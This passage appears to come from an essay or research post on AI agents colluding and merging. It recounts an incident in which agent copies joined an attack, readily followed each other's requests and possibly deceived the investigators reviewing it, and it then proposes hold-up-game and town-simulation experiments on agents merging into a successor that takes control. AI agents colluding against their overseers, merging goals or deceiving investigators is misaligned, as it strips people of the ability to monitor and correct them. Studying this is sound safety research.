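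About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the episode shows little about agents from rival developers. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

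### A test of the choice to merge

There appears to be no documented case of separately trained agents with different goals choosing to merge. The published experiments on trade and hold-up did not offer agents that choice.

Researchers could let the agents merge in the hold-up game. Before the seller decides whether to adapt the product, the two agents could pay $2,000 to hand everything over to a joint successor. The successor would adapt the product, because this creates a net value of $22,000 − $8,000 = $14,000. After the cost of merging, $12,000 would be left to share. If the agents stay separate, they create $10,000 without a contract or with the renegotiable option, and $14,000 with the option that rules out renegotiation. The theory therefore predicts that they will merge in the first two cases but not in the third. If merging cost $5,000, only $9,000 would be left, so they should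 never merge. If agents merged even when a binding option protected the investment, they would have some reason other than avoiding hold-up.

In this game both agents try to make money, so a merger would amount to an agreement to share profits. To test a merger of goals, researchers would need agents with different goals. For example, they could train one model to fill a simulated town with parks and another to fill it with houses. The agents could trade land, let one of them take control, or write instructions for a successor that would permanently take over both their holdings. The researchers could vary how thoroughly the agents may test the successor, how long the game lasts and how reliably it enforces trades. If the theory is right, the agents should merge more often when they can test the successor more easily, and less often when trades are enforced more reliably.

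The models' training data may also include stories such as *AI 2027*, and the models might merge because AIs in those stories do. A single merger would therefore be weak evidence for the transaction-cost theory. It would be more informative if the agents merged when merging cost less than trading and stopped when it cost more.
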